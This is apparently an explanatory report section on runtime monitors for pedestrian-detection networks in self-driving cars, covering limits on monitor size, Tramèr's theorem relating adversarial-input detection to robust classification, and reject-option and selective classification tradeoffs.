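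A monitor that detects missed pedestrians can also be used to locate them. Suppose an image is divided into 100 squares, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever a pedestrian's feet are in a square that the primary system has not listed. If the monitor is given a list of every square except one, it will raise an alarm only if someone's feet are in the missing square. Repeating this check for all 100 squares locates everyone in the image. A perfect general-purpose monitor for missed pedestrians is therefore about as hard to build as a perfect pedestrian detector, apart from the extra computation needed to run 100 checks.

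### A monitor fitted to one network

A monitor in a real car only has to check one primary system, so it can be simpler than that system. If the network were perfect, the perfect monitor would be a single line of code that never raised an alarm. Or suppose the network is perfect except for a software fault that reverses its answer whenever an image's average brightness is below 20. A perfect monitor would then only have to compare the brightness with 20, even though recognising a pedestrian is still a hard problem.

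The formula for reversing answers gives a lower limit on the monitor's size:

size of *m* ≥ size of the smallest perfect classifier − size of *f*

A network and its perfect monitor together make a perfect classifier, so their combined size must be at least that of the smallest perfect classifier, ignoring the small step that combines their answers. Suppose the smallest perfect classifier needs 120 million parameters. If the network has 100 million, its perfect monitor needs at least 20 million. If the network has 150 million, the formula sets no useful minimum, and the monitor could be tiny.

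Nobody knows how large a perfect pedestrian classifier would have to be, so engineers cannot calculate the limit for a real car. The same reasoning applies to computation, since running both components on an image is one way to solve the task. It does not apply directly to assurance, because two components may be harder to assure together than separately.

A tiny monitor may be possible in principle, but one may not exist for a particular network. If the network's mistakes follow no simple pattern, the perfect monitor could be larger than a perfect classifier, because it has to account for both the correct answers and the network's quirks. Engineers are also likely to find and fix the mistakes with simple patterns first, which would help explain why Terrosi and colleagues' monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes as the controller improved.

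Even if a small monitor exists, engineers still have to find it. Fenn and colleagues point out that a monitor is hard to specify for inputs that look like the training data but still make the network fail, because engineers don't anticipate those inputs. A general-purpose monitor would not have to be refitted after each update to the network, but it would have to solve the whole detection task.

### Adversarial inputs

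An adversarial input is an image altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting these inputs and classifying them correctly are closely related tasks, though many researchers had expected detection to be easier.

The theorem concerns a classifier that can reject an image instead of answering. It is robust at distance *ε* (the Greek letter epsilon) for an image if it classifies the original correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within distance *ε*. Tramèr shows how to turn it into an ordinary classifier, one that always answers, that is robust at distance *ε* ÷ 2:

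1. Give the altered image to the rejecting classifier. If it answers, use that answer.
2. If it rejects the image, search all the images within *ε* ÷ 2 of the altered one for any that it does not reject, and use the answer for that image.

The search always succeeds, because the rejecting classifier accepts the original image, which is within *ε* ÷ 2 of the altered one. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most *ε* ÷ 2 + *ε* ÷ 2 = *ε* from the original. Within that distance, the rejecting classifier never gives a wrong answer, so its answer for the image found is correct.

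Suppose a rejecting classifier is robust to an attacker who changes every colour value in an image by up to 8 levels out of 255. The theorem then gives an ordinary classifier that is robust to changes of up to 4 levels. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to nine values within that smaller range, so the number of images to search can have more than 2,900 digits.

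The new classifier is therefore useless in practice, but it needs no more training data than the original one. Tramèr argues that this matters because evidence suggests that a shortage of data, rather than computing power, limits robust classifiers. If so, a claim to detect nearly all adversarial inputs should be as surprising as a claim to classify nearly all of them correctly at half the distance.

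A similar construction works in the other direction. An ordinary classifier that is robust at *ε* ÷ 2 can become a rejecting classifier that is robust at *ε*, by rejecting any image within *ε* ÷ 2 of one that the original classifier labels differently. The rejecting classifier may also reject some unaltered images that the original classified correctly.

Tramèr used the theorem to examine 14 published defences. In 12 cases, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One defence for small colour photographs had a claimed accuracy of 75% against altered images, counting a rejected altered image as a success. This implied that an ordinary classifier could achieve 75% accuracy against alterations half as large, while the best known one achieved 30%.

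Another defence, by Raghuram and colleagues, misclassified 5% of unaltered images, missed up to 19% of attacks and had a false-alarm rate of up to 20%. Even if none of these errors overlapped, it would succeed on 100 − 5 − 19 − 20 = 56% of images. The best ordinary classifier at half the distance succeeded on only 10%. In a test on handwritten digits, the same researchers allowed changes larger than the average distance between an image and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have turned one digit into another.

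The claims were probably too strong because most of the researchers had tested their defences only against fixed attacks, not attacks designed to defeat them. Other researchers later broke many of the defences. Where robustness was mathematically proven, the results agreed closely with the theorem. One ordinary classifier was provably robust on 39% of images for changes of up to 4 levels, and one rejecting classifier on 37% for changes of up to 8.

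The theorem does not apply to ordinary perception errors, because its proof relies on a nearby original image that the classifier gets right. If a detector misses a pedestrian in a grey coat against a grey wall, there may be no such image. Fog can change most of the pixels by far more than a few levels, so the clear image may not count as nearby. The theorem also requires a distance measure under which going through an intermediate image is never shorter than going directly. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for a sticker on an object, the number of neighbouring pixels it changes, does not meet this requirement.

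The theorem also concerns the worst possible alteration of an input. A monitor that catches 90% of natural misses could be very useful on the road even if a skilled attacker could defeat it every time. The theorem also allows unlimited computation, so it does not rule out a small, fast detector of adversarial inputs for a task that has no small, fast robust classifier.

### What a monitor can give up

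A monitor can be much simpler than the primary system if it is allowed to make one type of error. Suppose it must catch every pedestrian the network misses but may also raise false alarms, such as flagging a litter bin when the network correctly answers "no pedestrian". It then only has to detect a broader category, such as "something solid", as the lidar monitors described earlier do. Reversing the network's flagged answers would label litter bins as pedestrians, so the monitor does not provide a good pedestrian classifier.

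A monitor that checks for the broader category raises false alarms on everything else in it. Jackson and colleagues see this as a conflict between a monitor that is simple enough to verify and one that steps in only when necessary.

Another option is to check a narrower property, such as whether an aircraft is inside its geofence, the area where it is permitted to fly. This is a simple task, and a monitor that does it can catch some consequences of a perception error without checking perception itself.

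An extra sensor can also make the monitor's task easier. If every pedestrian carried a radio beacon that transmitted their position, a few lines of code could compare the beacons with the detector's list and find everyone it had missed. The argument about reversing answers would still hold, but the resulting pedestrian detector would be simple because it used the beacons. The primary system could use them too, but it would still need a network to recognise everything without a beacon. Real sensors provide less information than these beacons would, but a laser can measure a distance that software would otherwise have to infer from pixels.

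The primary system can also help by supplying evidence for the monitor to check. It is much easier to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 than to find the two factors. Similarly, in certified control, the primary system chooses lidar points and the monitor only checks them.

This kind of evidence is harder to provide for pedestrians. A primary system can show that a pedestrian is present by identifying the pixels she occupies, but a missed detection is a false claim that nobody is there. Lidar points can support a claim that a space is empty, but no similar set of camera pixels can show that nobody is standing in a dark doorway.

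### Trading coverage for errors

A monitor that raises an alarm when it is unsure makes fewer errors but gives up some useful operation. Classification with a reject option is the theory of this tradeoff. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces the cost-based version to a 1970 paper by Chow. That version assigns a cost of 1 to a wrong answer and a smaller cost, *c*, to a rejection.

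*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for a yes-or-no task. If a wrong answer has a cost of 1 and rejecting an image has a cost *c* of 0.2, the classifier should answer "pedestrian" when the probability of a pedestrian is above 0.8, answer "no pedestrian" when it is below 0.2, and reject the image otherwise. At a probability of 0.1, for example, the answer "no pedestrian" has an expected cost of 0.1, which is less than the cost of rejecting.

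If a car's missing a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as its slowing down needlessly, its vision system should answer "no pedestrian" only when the probability of a pedestrian is below about 0.001. The monitor only has to judge which side of this threshold an image falls on, so it doesn't need to distinguish a probability of 0.0005 from one of 0.00001. But because the threshold is so low, even this is difficult if missed pedestrians are rare in the monitor's training data.

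Coverage is the share of images that the system answers. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that rejects every wrong answer before it rejects any right one. If the classifier's accuracy without rejection is *a*, the ideal accuracy at coverage *k* is:

- 1, if *k* is no more than *a*
- *a* ÷ *k*, if *k* is more than *a*

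The table applies this to 1,000 images, 900 of which the network gets right. The last three columns describe an invented monitor that is better than chance but far from ideal.

| Coverage | Ideal accuracy | Monitor's accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 100 | 0 |
| 95% | 94.7% | 92.6% | 70 | 20 |
| 90% | 100% | 94.4% | 50 | 50 |
| 70% | 100% | 97.1% | 20 | 220 |
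| 50% | 100% | 98.0% | 10 | 410 |

If every image counts equally, the last two columns correspond to the residual hazard and availability cost that Guerin and colleagues defined. The monitor removes half of the errors by rejecting 10% of the images. To remove 90% of the errors, it must reject half of the images, most of which the network got right. Engineers can move between the rows by changing a threshold, without retraining the network.

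To remove every error at 90% coverage, the ideal system must reject exactly the 100 images that the network got wrong. On a yes-or-no task, that would again make it a perfect classifier. A simple monitor can reach a low error rate by reducing coverage, but the closer it comes to the ideal at high coverage, the more of the original task it has to solve.

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap between real and ideal systems to five causes:

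- some images are ambiguous even to the best possible classifier
- the classifier is too limited for the task
- the confidence scores put images in the wrong order
- there is too little data to measure performance precisely
- training is imperfect, or conditions have changed since training

Rescaling the confidence scores to match the real error rates more closely, a common remedy, usually does little to close the gap because it rarely changes the order of the images. If a wrong answer scores 0.9 and a right one scores 0.8, reducing the scores to 0.7 and 0.6 still ranks the wrong answer higher. Rabanser and Papernot found that methods using more information about the input could improve the order. A monitor may therefore benefit less from an elaborate adjustment of the detector's confidence than from a new source of information.

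Overall accuracy can also hide a high miss rate, because most parts of most images contain no pedestrian. Suppose engineers cut 10,000 patches from camera images:

| | Clear patches | Blurred patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Background | 8,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

The classifier labels every clear patch correctly but cannot tell the blurred ones apart. If it labels all the blurred patches as background, it is wrong about only 1% of the 10,000 patches but misses 10% of the pedestrians. If it labels them all as pedestrians, it misses no pedestrians but raises 1,000 false alarms, on 11% of the background patches. It cannot label all 10,000 patches and keep both error rates below 1%. Rejecting the 1,100 blurred patches removes both kinds of error but reduces coverage to 89%.

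Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, developed a method for setting these two limits separately. Engineers choose a maximum error rate for each class, counting only the cases that the system answers. The method then chooses two thresholds using labelled examples that the network was not trained on. The system gives one answer for scores above the upper threshold, the other for scores below the lower threshold, and leaves the rest undecided. It meets both limits with a probability that engineers choose in advance, such as 95%, even if the network's scores are poor, although it then leaves more cases undecided.

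Rava and Gang tested the method on predictions of reoffending and credit default, not on images. In the reoffending test, with both error rates limited to 25%, a conventional method that had to answer every case usually met the limit for one class but not the other. The new method typically met it for both by leaving some cases undecided.

For a car, each undecided image still requires a recovery action. The guarantee also holds only if the pedestrians on the road resemble those in the labelled examples. It stays valid if pedestrians become more or less common, as when the car drives from a suburb into a city centre, but it may not cover pedestrians in heavy winter coats if engineers collected the examples in summer.
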